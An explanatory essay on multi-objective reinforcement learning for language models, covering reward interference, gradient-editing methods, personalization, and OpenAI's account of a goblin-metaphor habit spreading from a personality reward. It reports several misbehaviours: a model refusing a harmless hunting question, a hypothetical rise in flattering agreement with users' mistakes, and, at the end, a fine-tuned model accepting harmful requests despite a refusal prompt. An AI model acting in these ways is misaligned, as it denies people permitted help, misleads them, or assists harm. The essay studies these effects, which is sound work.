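$$s(x,y)=\sum_m w_m\, r_m(x,y).$$

Here $r_m$ is the reward for objective $m$, and $w_m$ is the weight the developer gives it. Training can raise the combined reward $s$ while one of its component rewards falls. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a condition that predicts which rewards will rise.

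They consider one small training step, which raises $s$ but pays a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy $p$. The best new policy has the same form as in the playful and terse example, with the current policy in place of the reference model:

$$p^+(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta s(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p}\big[e^{\eta s(x,y')}\big]}.$$

The step size $\eta$ plays the role of $1/\beta$. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1+\eta s$, and the formula becomes

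$$p^+(y\mid x)\approx p(y\mid x)\,\big(1+\eta\,(s(x,y)-\bar s(x))\big),$$

where $\bar s$ is the current average score. Responses that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying these new probabilities by $r_m$ and adding over all responses gives the change in objective $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_m]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r_m]\approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[r_m\,(s-\bar s)\big]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(r_m,s).$$

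The covariance is positive if responses with an above-average $r_m$ tend to have an above-average $s$. To first order in $\eta$, an objective rises only if its reward has a positive average covariance with the combined score over the training prompts. If the combined score is a weighted sum of the rewards, the covariance equals $\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j)$.

Suppose two rewards have equal weights of 0.5. Across the policy's current responses, the first reward has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 4, and the covariance between them is −1.2. Then

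$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,s)=0.5\times 1+0.5\times(-1.2)=-0.1,$$
$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_2,s)=0.5\times(-1.2)+0.5\times 4=1.4.$$

The first objective falls and the second rises, although the developer weighted them equally. The second reward varies more, so it mostly determines which responses have a high combined score. The combined score still rises, at a rate of 0.65.

Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 makes the first covariance +0.12 and the second +0.88, so both objectives rise. This happens for any weight on the first objective between about 0.55 and 0.77, a range that excludes equal weights. Some steps therefore improve both objectives even though the two rewards conflict throughout.

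A developer might try to fix the imbalance by dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding them. In the example, this halves the second reward, giving the original rewards weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and both objectives rise. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026), which studies control problems rather than language models, treats this reweighting as a distortion. The standard deviations depend on the policy's current behavior, so the effective weights change during training even if nobody changes the settings. Whether dividing is a correction or a distortion depends on whether the developer meant one point to be worth the same in both rewards.

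The covariances also depend on the current policy, so an objective can rise early in training and fall later. If every current response scores the same on an objective, its variance and covariance are zero, and it has no influence on the step. In one of Lu and Jiang's experiments, a toxicity classifier scored harmlessness at 0.999 before training, and the score stayed there. Its average covariance with the combined score was 0.00. A reward like this can counteract the others only once some sampled responses violate it.

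### Nine algorithms and a falling accuracy score

Lu and Jiang then trained real models. Their main test used MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, with three rewards, each 0 or 1. A response earned the accuracy reward if its final answer was correct. It earned the clarity reward if it marked its answer and showed its steps, such as with a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". It earned the conciseness reward if it was shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

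One study compared nine ways of combining the rewards, five that combine the scores and four that combine the gradients (the directions in which each reward would change the weights). On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, eight methods made responses shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak, and the ninth never learned the task. Under the same procedure on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a slightly larger and newer model, most methods improved all three objectives, and only the plain weighted sum caused interference.

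The problem also appeared in larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from 0.50 to 0.38 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and from 0.74 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Ministral. Qwen3-8B-Base, however, improved on everything, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.31 to 0.80. Its responses shrank to about 650 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while those of the models that lost accuracy shrank to about 100. This suggests those models lost accuracy because they stopped writing out enough of their working.

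Reinforcement learning can be unstable with even one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone.

| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

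Accuracy also fell when it was the only reward, but by less than half as much, so the other rewards account for most of the loss. Training on all three rewards still helped the model a great deal, since its accuracy started at 0.02. The result is more worrying for the instruction-tuned version, whose accuracy started at 0.48 and ended between 0.38 and 0.46.

The conciseness reward pushes unusually hard for short responses because its threshold is the average length of past responses. As responses get shorter, the threshold falls, and the model has to keep shortening them to earn the point. A fixed length limit might have done less damage. The worst failures on other tasks also involved this reward. On a programming test, the share of programs that passed fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their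 content.

### Why conflicting gradients don't explain the fall

A common explanation for such failures is that the objectives' gradients conflict. An objective's gradient lists how fast the objective would rise as each of the model's weights increases. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, which means that a small step along one lowers the other objective.

Lu and Jiang measured the cosine similarity between the objectives' gradients in three models. It was mostly zero or positive and moved toward zero during training. If no two gradients conflict, a small step along their weighted sum can't lower any of the objectives, so accuracy should not have fallen.

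The covariance law has the same problem. It works on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as word limits. The helpfulness reward, a crude one that counts words up to 150, covaried negatively with the combined score on 42% of prompts, and it ended 0.04 below its starting value while instruction following gained 0.19. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance with the combined score was negative on almost no training prompts.

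Lu and Jiang say the mismatch arises because the law covers only one update. This can't be the whole explanation, because a series of small steps that each raise accuracy should raise it overall. The real steps may be too large for the approximation to hold. The law also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response independently, but an update to a real network changes the probabilities of many responses at once, including those to the test problems.

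A second theory for why some models suffer and others don't is that training can stall near a solution that favors the easy objectives. This can happen if the policy gives the best response very little probability, or if different tokens' contributions to the gradient cancel. The theory remains untested because the quantities it requires take too much computation to calculate for modern language models. For now, a developer can't predict from a model's description whether it will behave like Qwen2.5 or like Qwen3, and has to track each objective separately.

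### Raising an objective's weight during training

Lu and Jiang built a controller called COVER that raises the weight of an objective in trouble. After each batch, it estimates the covariance between each objective's reward and the size of the update that each response receives. It keeps a moving average $\bar c_m$ of this covariance and compares it with a target $c_m^*$. If the average is too low, it increases the logarithm of the objective's weight:

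$$\log w_m \leftarrow \log w_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^*-\bar c_m).$$

The method never lowers an objective's weight, although that objective's share of the total falls if the other weights rise. If all the covariances meet their targets, training continues with an ordinary weighted sum of the objectives.

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER cut the accuracy drop from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. But the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and responses grew from 116 tokens to 189.

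These figures come from the highest target tested, 0.40. The measured covariance was usually between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight on every step, until it made up 74% of the total weight. At a target of 0.15, which is within the normal range, the drop was 0.165, no better than without the controller. The improvement on this test may therefore come mainly from steadily increasing the accuracy weight.

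On IFEval, Lu and Jiang tested whether the timing of the changes matters by fixing the weights at the averages COVER had used. COVER scored 0.714 on instruction following, compared with 0.676 for the fixed weights, but the fixed weights did better on helpfulness. On the programming test, COVER cut the loss in passing programs from 14.1 to 9.0 percentage points. It had no effect on the collapse of the news summaries, most of which happened before it could respond. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a modest target of 0.10 helped, but a target of 0.40 led to a larger average drop than training without COVER.

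### Why separate users need not conflict

Now suppose each response has only one reward, but the reward depends on the user. The training objective is then a weighted sum of ordinary RLHF objectives, one for each user. The objective for user $u$ uses that user's reward $r_u$ and has weight $q_u$, the user's share of the training prompts.

If the policy can treat each user separately, every term in the sum has its own set of probabilities, and training can maximize the terms one at a time. The solution for each user is the reference policy reweighted by that user's reward:

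$$\pi^\star(y\mid x,u)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This formula doesn't include $q_u$ or any other user's reward, so someone who supplies one prompt in a million would get the same policy as if they had supplied all of them. Even exactly opposed rewards, such as those of the labeled playful and terse groups, don't interfere with each other.

A real policy computes all these probabilities from the same weights $\theta$. Let $J_u(\theta)$ be user $u$'s expected reward and $g_u$ its gradient. A training step for another user, $v$, moves the weights by $\eta g_v$ and changes $u$'s expected reward by

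$$J_u(\theta+\eta g_v)-J_u(\theta)\approx \eta\; g_u\cdot g_v.$$

Training meant for $v$ helps $u$ if the inner product is positive and hurts $u$ if it is negative. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the step size.

A model with three weights is enough to illustrate this. Let the log-odds of a playful answer be $a+b_p$ under the playful label and $a+b_t$ under the terse label, with all three weights starting at zero. Each group's reward is 1 for its preferred style and 0 for the other. In the order $(a,b_p,b_t)$, the gradients are

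$$g_p=\tfrac14(1,1,0),\qquad g_t=\tfrac14(-1,0,-1),\qquad g_p\cdot g_t=-\tfrac1{16}.$$

A step of size 0.1 for the playful group raises that group's expected reward by about 0.0125 and lowers the terse group's by about 0.006. The decrease comes entirely from the change in $a$, the weight shared by both labels.

If the developer trains on both groups equally, the changes to $a$ cancel, while $b_p$ rises and $b_t$ falls. Both groups then get what they want, even though their gradients conflict on the first step. Without $b_p$ and $b_t$, the two gradients would cancel and nobody's answers would improve. A developer can therefore use a negative inner product to detect harm from one step, but not to determine whether further training on both rewards can repair it.

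With many users, small negative inner products between gradients can add up. Suppose a provider averages the gradients of one unusual user and 1,000 others, all of equal length, and the unusual user's gradient has a cosine similarity of −0.01 with each of the others. Each conflict is almost too weak to measure, but together the other users' gradients lower the unusual user's reward ten times as fast as that user's own gradient raises it.

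A training step meant for one user can also hurt that same user. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, studied models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. To first order, a step changes the quality of the user's texts by the inner product of the step and the gradient of quality. This inner product can be negative when the preferred text won for a reason other than quality, such as having a higher probability under the model. Training then appears to make progress while the user's texts get worse. In tests on personalized text generation, choosing pairs with a large gap in measured quality gave better results than standard methods.

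### How much one policy can hold

Whether each user gets the policy that separate training would have given them depends partly on the capacity of the shared weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) proves that a single policy can offer close to the best possible trade-offs, but the proof assumes that the policy's weights can come within a small distance of every user's best policy at once.

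Another experiment tested a single policy, with Llama 2 7B as the base model. A line at the start of the prompt stated the user's priorities, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the reward weighted the two objectives accordingly. The single policy matched or beat eleven models that were each trained separately for one setting, and it took about 9 hours of computing on one processor instead of 102. This suggests that a model of this size has enough capacity for a few objectives, and that training for one setting may even help others. The result may not extend to thousands of independent tastes, because the tests covered only two or three objectives.

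A policy with enough capacity can still do badly on priorities it rarely trains on. When Lee, Cho and Park mostly sampled balanced priorities, the policy learned to trade harmlessness against helpfulness but did badly at trading humor against helpfulness. For that pair, sampling mostly extreme priorities worked better. Their method keeps adjusting the sampling toward the priorities where the current policy earns the least reward, and it matched or beat the best fixed sampling on both pairs. But because it targets low-scoring priorities, it may also spend training on ones where no answer could score well.

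The method lets users set how cautious the model is. Asked which animals one could hunt for fun, the model with all the weight on helpfulness listed deer, ducks and bears. With an even split, it also advised checking local laws and getting a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Refusing a question about hunting may be excessive, but the same setting would also affect questions the model should refuse. A developer who wants to keep some limits fixed has to leave them out of the part of the reward that users can change.

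### When the system has the wrong user in mind

The policy also has to know whose reward applies. Suppose the playful and terse groups are equally large and the system assigns the wrong label to a quarter of the people in each. During training, three quarters of the answers under the playful label then come from people who want playfulness and one quarter from people who don't. The playful answer's average lead drops from 1 point to

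$$0.75\times 1+0.25\times(-1)=0.5.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, labeling mistakes reduce the best policy's share of playful answers under the playful label from 88% to 73%. The same mistakes happen again when people use the product, so someone who wants playfulness gets it only 62% of the time. Labels that are wrong half the time are no better than no labels.

Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, tested a method that depends on grouping users correctly. It modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. The modified version instead uses the running average and standard deviation of all past rewards for the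 user's group.

The argument for the new method is that GRPO gives some groups more influence than others. If a group's responses earn a reward of 1 with probability $\rho$ and 0 otherwise, the average size of the normalized reward is $2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. This is 1.00 for a group satisfied half the time, but only 0.60 for a group satisfied 10% or 90% of the time. But this example doesn't quite support the new method. If all of a group's prompts are equally hard, the running statistics match the statistics for a single prompt, and the new method gives the same numbers as GRPO. It can only help by treating a group's easy and hard prompts differently.

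The main test used movie ratings. The model saw a user's profile and viewing history and had to pick the next movie that person watched.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best-served and worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Wang, Peters and colleagues' method | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The two personalized methods were almost equally accurate on average, but the gap between groups was twice as large with variational preference learning. Wang, Peters and colleagues' method lost its advantage over GRPO when they assigned users to groups at random, and the gain shrank gradually as they replaced more of the correct group labels with random ones. The wrong labels affected only how training normalized the rewards, because the prompt still described the right person. A product that guesses a user's group wrong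 may also describe the wrong person in the prompt. Their test also had a correct answer for every user, so it provides little evidence about what happens when two users want opposite answers to the same question.

### Editing the gradients

Since one reward's step can harm another objective or user, several methods change the gradients before combining them. The best known, PCGrad, dates from 2020. If two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

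$$\tilde g_1=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2,\qquad \tilde g_2=g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1.$$

PCGrad then adds $\tilde g_1$ and $\tilde g_2$. If the two original gradients have the same length, the result points in the same direction as their plain sum but is longer. For the equally large playful and terse groups, PCGrad therefore has the same effect as a larger step size.

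PCGrad matters more when one group dominates. Suppose 80% of the training prompts come from the playful group and 20% from the terse group. In the three-weight model, a plain weighted sum initially lowers the terse group's reward because the playful group's gradient outweighs the terse group's. PCGrad changes the effective weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.6, which raises both groups' rewards. It works here by giving the smaller gradient more weight, much as COVER does for an objective with low covariance.

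PCGrad's guarantee is narrow. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which uses PCGrad to train tool-using agents, points out that the method's formulas describe only the local geometry. Real steps are finite, and developers estimate the gradients from small batches, so either objective can still get worse. With three or more objectives, removing a conflict with the third gradient can bring back a conflict with the second, so one pass of PCGrad may leave a direction that still harms one of the objectives, as *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies PCGrad to several objectives at once in a controller for humanoid robots and compares the gradients in random order.

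Lu and Jiang saw little conflict between gradients, but it is common in some other systems. *ACE-SQL* (2026) describes one model that learns both to find the relevant columns of a database and to write the query. The gradients of these two tasks conflicted often throughout training, and adding them together could weaken both abilities, so the researchers used PCGrad. This model had two different tasks, while Lu and Jiang's rewards all scored the same answer. Training for opposed personalities might resemble either case, and a developer would have to measure the gradients to find out.

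If a developer cares more about protecting one objective than about treating all of them equally, they can edit only the other gradients. For example, when a personality's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, this method removes the conflicting part from the personality's gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. *CORD* (2026) applies such a one-sided rule to agents that learn from rewards and from imitating another model at the same time, and its main comparisons protect the learning from rewards. The protection covers only the batch that supplies the protected gradient, so a safety batch containing only ordinary prompts might miss harm that appears under a personality prompt.

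Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, rank basic quality, such as accuracy and completeness, above rewards for clicks and likes. They trained a model for the online retailer JD.com to pick out terms in product descriptions and explain them to shoppers. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat the same model trained with GRPO by 10.5% on completeness and 2.9% on accuracy, and its scores fluctuated less late in training.

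The priority order may not have produced these gains. Mao and colleagues convert the gradients into a set of perpendicular directions and rebuild the summed gradient from them, but in their formula the result is identical to the original sum. The update changes only when they limit how far it can move in each direction, using gradients from prompts that ask the model to be accurate and complete. They also smooth the rewards and correct the click data for how often shoppers saw each product, and either change could have helped.

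Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, build on CAGrad, a method that starts from the weighted average of the gradients and searches nearby directions for the one that most improves the worst-off objective. The search can overcorrect toward an objective that the user considers unimportant. Chen and colleagues prevent this by capping each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it. They tested their version on summarization and on balancing helpfulness with harmlessness, using Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. It achieved better trade-offs than other methods that train directly on preference pairs.

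Chen and colleagues also prove that if their training settles, it settles at a point where no small change to the weights improves every objective. Ordinary training on the weighted sum could stop at the same point. So their method may follow a better path and reach a better stopping point, but it doesn't remove the compromise built into the weights.

Methods that edit gradients also have to compute a separate gradient for each reward, each with its own pass through the model. This is practical for two or three objectives but not for a separate reward per user, so a provider would first have to sort its users into a few groups. None of these methods can protect a behavior that no reward measures, because the developer has no gradient for that behavior to compare with the others.

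## How a reward for one ChatGPT personality changed the whole model

A behavior that no reward measures can become more common for months before anyone looks for the cause. This happened with ChatGPT, which began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors in answers on unrelated subjects. In an explanation published on April 29, 2026, OpenAI traced the habit to ChatGPT's training for the Nerdy personality.

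### The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

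The habit may be older than that. One blogger (Ace Linguist, 2026) found goblins and gremlins in her chats going back to GPT-4o. She had assumed that OpenAI wanted them there to imitate the humor on Tumblr, a social network whose users often call themselves goblins. An earlier start fits OpenAI's explanation, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally.

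GPT-5.4, released in ChatGPT on March 5, 2026, brought a larger rise in goblin metaphors. Users also noticed the rise and discussed it on the forum Hacker News under the title *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* One commenter suggested that such metaphors are shorthand for hidden complexity, as when engineers speak of gremlins in a machine.

A general habit of speech should appear fairly evenly across ChatGPT's users. But OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so the average Nerdy response had

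$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. This makes it hard to believe a claim in eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* that the tic was appearing in almost every conversation. If ordinary answers had contained one goblin in every ten, the average Nerdy answer would have needed about eight.

Some of this concentration would have occurred without any special training. The Nerdy system prompt asked for "playful use of language" and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness, which invites creature metaphors. The prompt is a weaker explanation for the growth from one model to the next. OpenAI broke down the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by personality:

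| Personality | Change in mentions | New level as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

OpenAI retired Nerdy on March 17, twelve days after releasing GPT-5.4. In that day's release note, OpenAI said it wanted to simplify the options and improve response quality, and didn't mention goblins. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 then dropped. If former Nerdy users now got goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. The rest had always come from answers to people who weren't using Nerdy.

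### What the reward audit measured

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare model outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Comparing outputs across different tasks could have been misleading if, for example, questions about fantasy games brought up more goblins and also happened to earn higher scores.

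The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored outputs with creature words higher than outputs without them in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward scored creature words higher. The smallest audit that could produce it has 21 datasets, with creature words ahead in 16. The figure doesn't measure how strongly the reward preferred those words, and it would be the same whether they led by a hundredth of a point or by two points. The Deep Feed (2026) misreported it as the reward scoring creature words 76.2% more favorably, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Blames Mis-Tuned Rewards* misreported it as a share of a single dataset.

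The size of the lead matters because it determines how fast the word spreads. Let $p$ be the share of answers under the Nerdy prompt that contain "goblin", and let $d$ be the average score of those answers minus the average score of the others. The covariance between containing the word and the score is then $p(1-p)d$. By the covariance law that Lu and Jiang derived, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the share by

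$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\, d.$$

For a rare word, $1-p$ is close to 1, so its share grows by a factor of about $1+\eta d$ per step, no matter how rare the word is. If the word stays rare and its lead stays the same, growth of 1% per step makes it 40 times as common after about 370 steps.

The audit doesn't establish why the creature outputs scored higher. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer noun and scoring the same answer again, but its account describes no such test. The word would spread in either case, because its covariance with the reward is positive, but the reason matters for repairing the reward. If the reward favored the word itself, that preference might be removable without much effect on the personality, but if the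 outputs scored higher because they were playful, a reward for playfulness would continue to favor goblins or something similar.

### The same rise without the Nerdy prompt

The audit explains why answers under the Nerdy prompt mentioned creatures so often, but not why other answers did. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased under the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so it concluded that the behavior had transferred from those answers to the others.

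The earlier three-weight model of playful and terse answers suggests how this could happen. Suppose the log-odds that an answer mentions goblins are $a+b$ under the Nerdy prompt and $a$ under every other prompt. If training raises $b$, goblins become more common only under the Nerdy prompt. If it raises the shared weight $a$ by $\delta$, goblins become about $e^{\delta}$ times as common under every prompt, as long as mentions are rare. If almost all of the learning went into $a$, one would expect nearly equal relative rises across prompts.

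The same relative increase is smaller in absolute terms when the starting rate is lower. Suppose goblins appear in 4% of Nerdy answers and 0.05% of other answers, roughly the ratio in ChatGPT's traffic. If both rates triple, the Nerdy rate rises by 8 percentage points and the other rate by 0.1 points. Most people who never chose Nerdy wouldn't notice. But they receive 39 times as many answers as Nerdy users, so about a third of the additional goblin mentions would be in their conversations.

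The production figures fit equal spread less well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under Default. In the model with $a$ and $b$, the shared weight would account for the factor of 1.6, and the Nerdy weight for a further factor of 24. The increases under Quirky and Friendly were in between, which suggests the habit spread most to styles that resemble Nerdy.

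OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the two results differ. The training curves may cover only part of what changed between the two releases, and users' questions differ from training tasks. Other rewards may also have suppressed the habit in plainer styles. Both results are consistent with some spillover, meaning that a behavior appears outside the condition in which it was rewarded. Only the training curves suggest that the spillover was nearly complete.

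### How reused outputs carried the habit into GPT-5.5

AI companies often train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers, which can include ones a policy wrote during reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes a loop that starts when training rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word. The policy then uses the word more often, and some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning. The model trained on them produces the word even more readily.

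Imitation alone reproduces the rate at which the word appears in the examples, so the loop spreads the habit to new users only if the examples contain more mentions of goblins than those users' answers did before. Mixing answers from different personalities is enough to raise the rate. Based on the published shares, the average response across all of ChatGPT contained 2.9 times as many mentions as the average response outside Nerdy. A model trained to imitate a representative sample of those responses, with the personality prompts removed, would mention goblins almost three times as often to ordinary users, even if no reward favored the word. If the Nerdy reward then raised the rate again, the next set of examples would contain still more mentions.

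This calculation is only an illustration, because OpenAI reused answers from training and OpenAI's account doesn't include the proportions or whether the Nerdy prompt stayed attached. OpenAI did find many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

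GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses left out of the comparison. According to a post quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, also reported a rise in creature words in its own traffic, where no instruction discouraged them.

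OpenAI's employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company added an instruction to Codex's prompt telling the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (Engadget, *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, 2026). The instruction appeared twice (Gizmodo, *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*). It only suppressed the habit, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back. To change future models, the company removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data.

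### How strong the evidence is

The case is evidence of spillover in a commercial product, and the developer had access to the rewards, training data and traffic. Outsiders could see the habit but had trouble explaining it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes a test of five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, each asked 20 times what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Only 2 of the 100 answers mentioned goblins, and both came from older models. The post cited this and similar results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, shortly before OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward.

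That mistake is understandable, since a habit can be common across millions of conversations and still rarely appear in a small test. Even if a model mentioned goblins in one answer out of ten, a very high rate, ten answers would still have a 35% chance of containing none. The test also used short, direct questions, while OpenAI had found goblins in metaphors. One reader of the post, whose custom instructions asked for a wry sense of humor, told GPT-5.5 that they liked goblins and reported that it then mentioned them every other turn.

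The evidence that the habit spread is stronger than the evidence for how it spread. It could have passed directly through the shared weights during reinforcement learning, through the reused answers, or both. OpenAI could have separated these routes by training four copies of the same model: one with the Nerdy reward, one with the reused answers, one with both and one with neither. It published no such experiment. GPT-5.5 can't settle the question either, because its training data contained the creature words and the Nerdy reward may also have been active, since training began before OpenAI found the cause.

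OpenAI saw the word become more common during training both with and without the Nerdy prompt, which favors direct transfer as the cause of at least part of the effect. But without a copy of the model trained on everything except the Nerdy reward, we can't rule out that some other reward raised the word's use in both conditions. Direct transfer is at least possible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins under one prompt, and the habit appeared under other prompts without this kind of loop.

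The behavior was also harmless. OpenAI reported no effect on ChatGPT's honesty, its refusals or the accuracy of its answers. A harmful habit might spread less easily, because developers train models to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests, which would discourage it. Probably no training discouraged ChatGPT from mentioning goblins until someone at OpenAI decided it did so too often. The case shows that a reward for one personality can affect everyone's model, but not how likely this is when other training discourages the behavior.

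### Why a less visible trait might have gone unnoticed

*the goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed ChatGPT's goblin habit only because a search for one noun reveals it, and that most effects of this kind will be subtler, such as a shift in how confident a model sounds. It also suggests that these subtler effects are probably much more common than the ones people notice. That is speculation, because nobody has counted the unnoticed cases, but there is good reason to think a less visible trait could have escaped OpenAI's attention for longer.

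If the Nerdy reward had made the model slightly more willing to agree with users' mistakes, the change would have been harder to detect than the rise in goblins. A simple word count shows "goblin" going from 100 mentions in a million answers to 275. To detect agreement with mistakes rising from 20% to 22%, a developer would have to find answers in which the user was wrong and judge whether the model went along. Doing this reliably would take about 6,500 such judgments for each version of the model, even if every judgment were correct. A single answer that agreed too readily also wouldn't stand out to anyone the way the first few goblins did to the safety researcher.

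On the other hand, developers already test for flattery and dishonesty, while probably nobody tested for goblins before November 2025. Users also notice tone as well as individual words, and their complaints about overfamiliarity started the first investigation. So a serious trait might have been harder to measure, but someone might have been more likely to look for it.

Finding the source would still have been difficult. OpenAI's first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated under one personality, which was only true because the habit had spread unevenly. If a trait spread equally to every setting, the developer would see nothing in the traffic to make it suspect a reward used for 2.5% of responses. It might notice a small rise in flattery across the whole product and look for the cause in the default personality's training.

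## Why behavior trained under one prompt appears under others

OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model's mentions of goblins still spread to other prompts. The reward trains the model to mention goblins under that prompt, but it doesn't train the model to leave them out elsewhere. It never scores ordinary answers, so it can't penalize goblins that appear in them.

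In the earlier example, all prompts share a weight $a$, and only the Nerdy prompt uses a weight $b$. If training raises the log-odds of a goblin under the Nerdy prompt by 4, it could do so by raising either weight by 4. Both changes would produce the same reward and the same KL penalty, provided the penalty is computed only on Nerdy prompts. But raising $a$ would multiply the odds of a goblin by about 55 under every prompt.

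The outcome then depends on how the training algorithm moves the weights. Gradient steps change $a$ and $b$ equally here, so each rises by 2, and the odds of a goblin under other prompts grow 7.4-fold. If the shared weight affects the answer three times as strongly, so that the log-odds are $3a+b$, each step moves $a$ three times as far as $b$, and each unit of movement in $a$ also changes the log-odds three times as much. The shared weight then accounts for nine tenths of the increase in log-odds, and the odds under other prompts grow about 37-fold. Real networks have billions of shared weights but also many ways to recognize a particular prompt, so this arithmetic can't predict which result to expect.

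### A shared default persona

Zhao and colleagues propose a persona hierarchy model, in which the default persona influences answers under every prompt and a prompted persona, such as an angel or a secretary, adds local changes on top. Under this model, if the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the shared part, and the new behavior spreads to other prompts. If it brings out a distant persona, fine-tuning mostly changes the local part, and the behavior stays with that persona. In the goblin example, training under a prompt close to the default would mostly change $a$, and training under a distant one would mostly change $b$.

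The researchers started with an experiment on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which had to answer harmful requests with one word, accept or refuse. With no system prompt, it accepted none of them. After they fine-tuned it to accept, again with no system prompt, it accepted all of them. When they then added a system prompt instructing it to refuse, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. The original model accepted 76.1% when a system prompt instructed it to accept everything.

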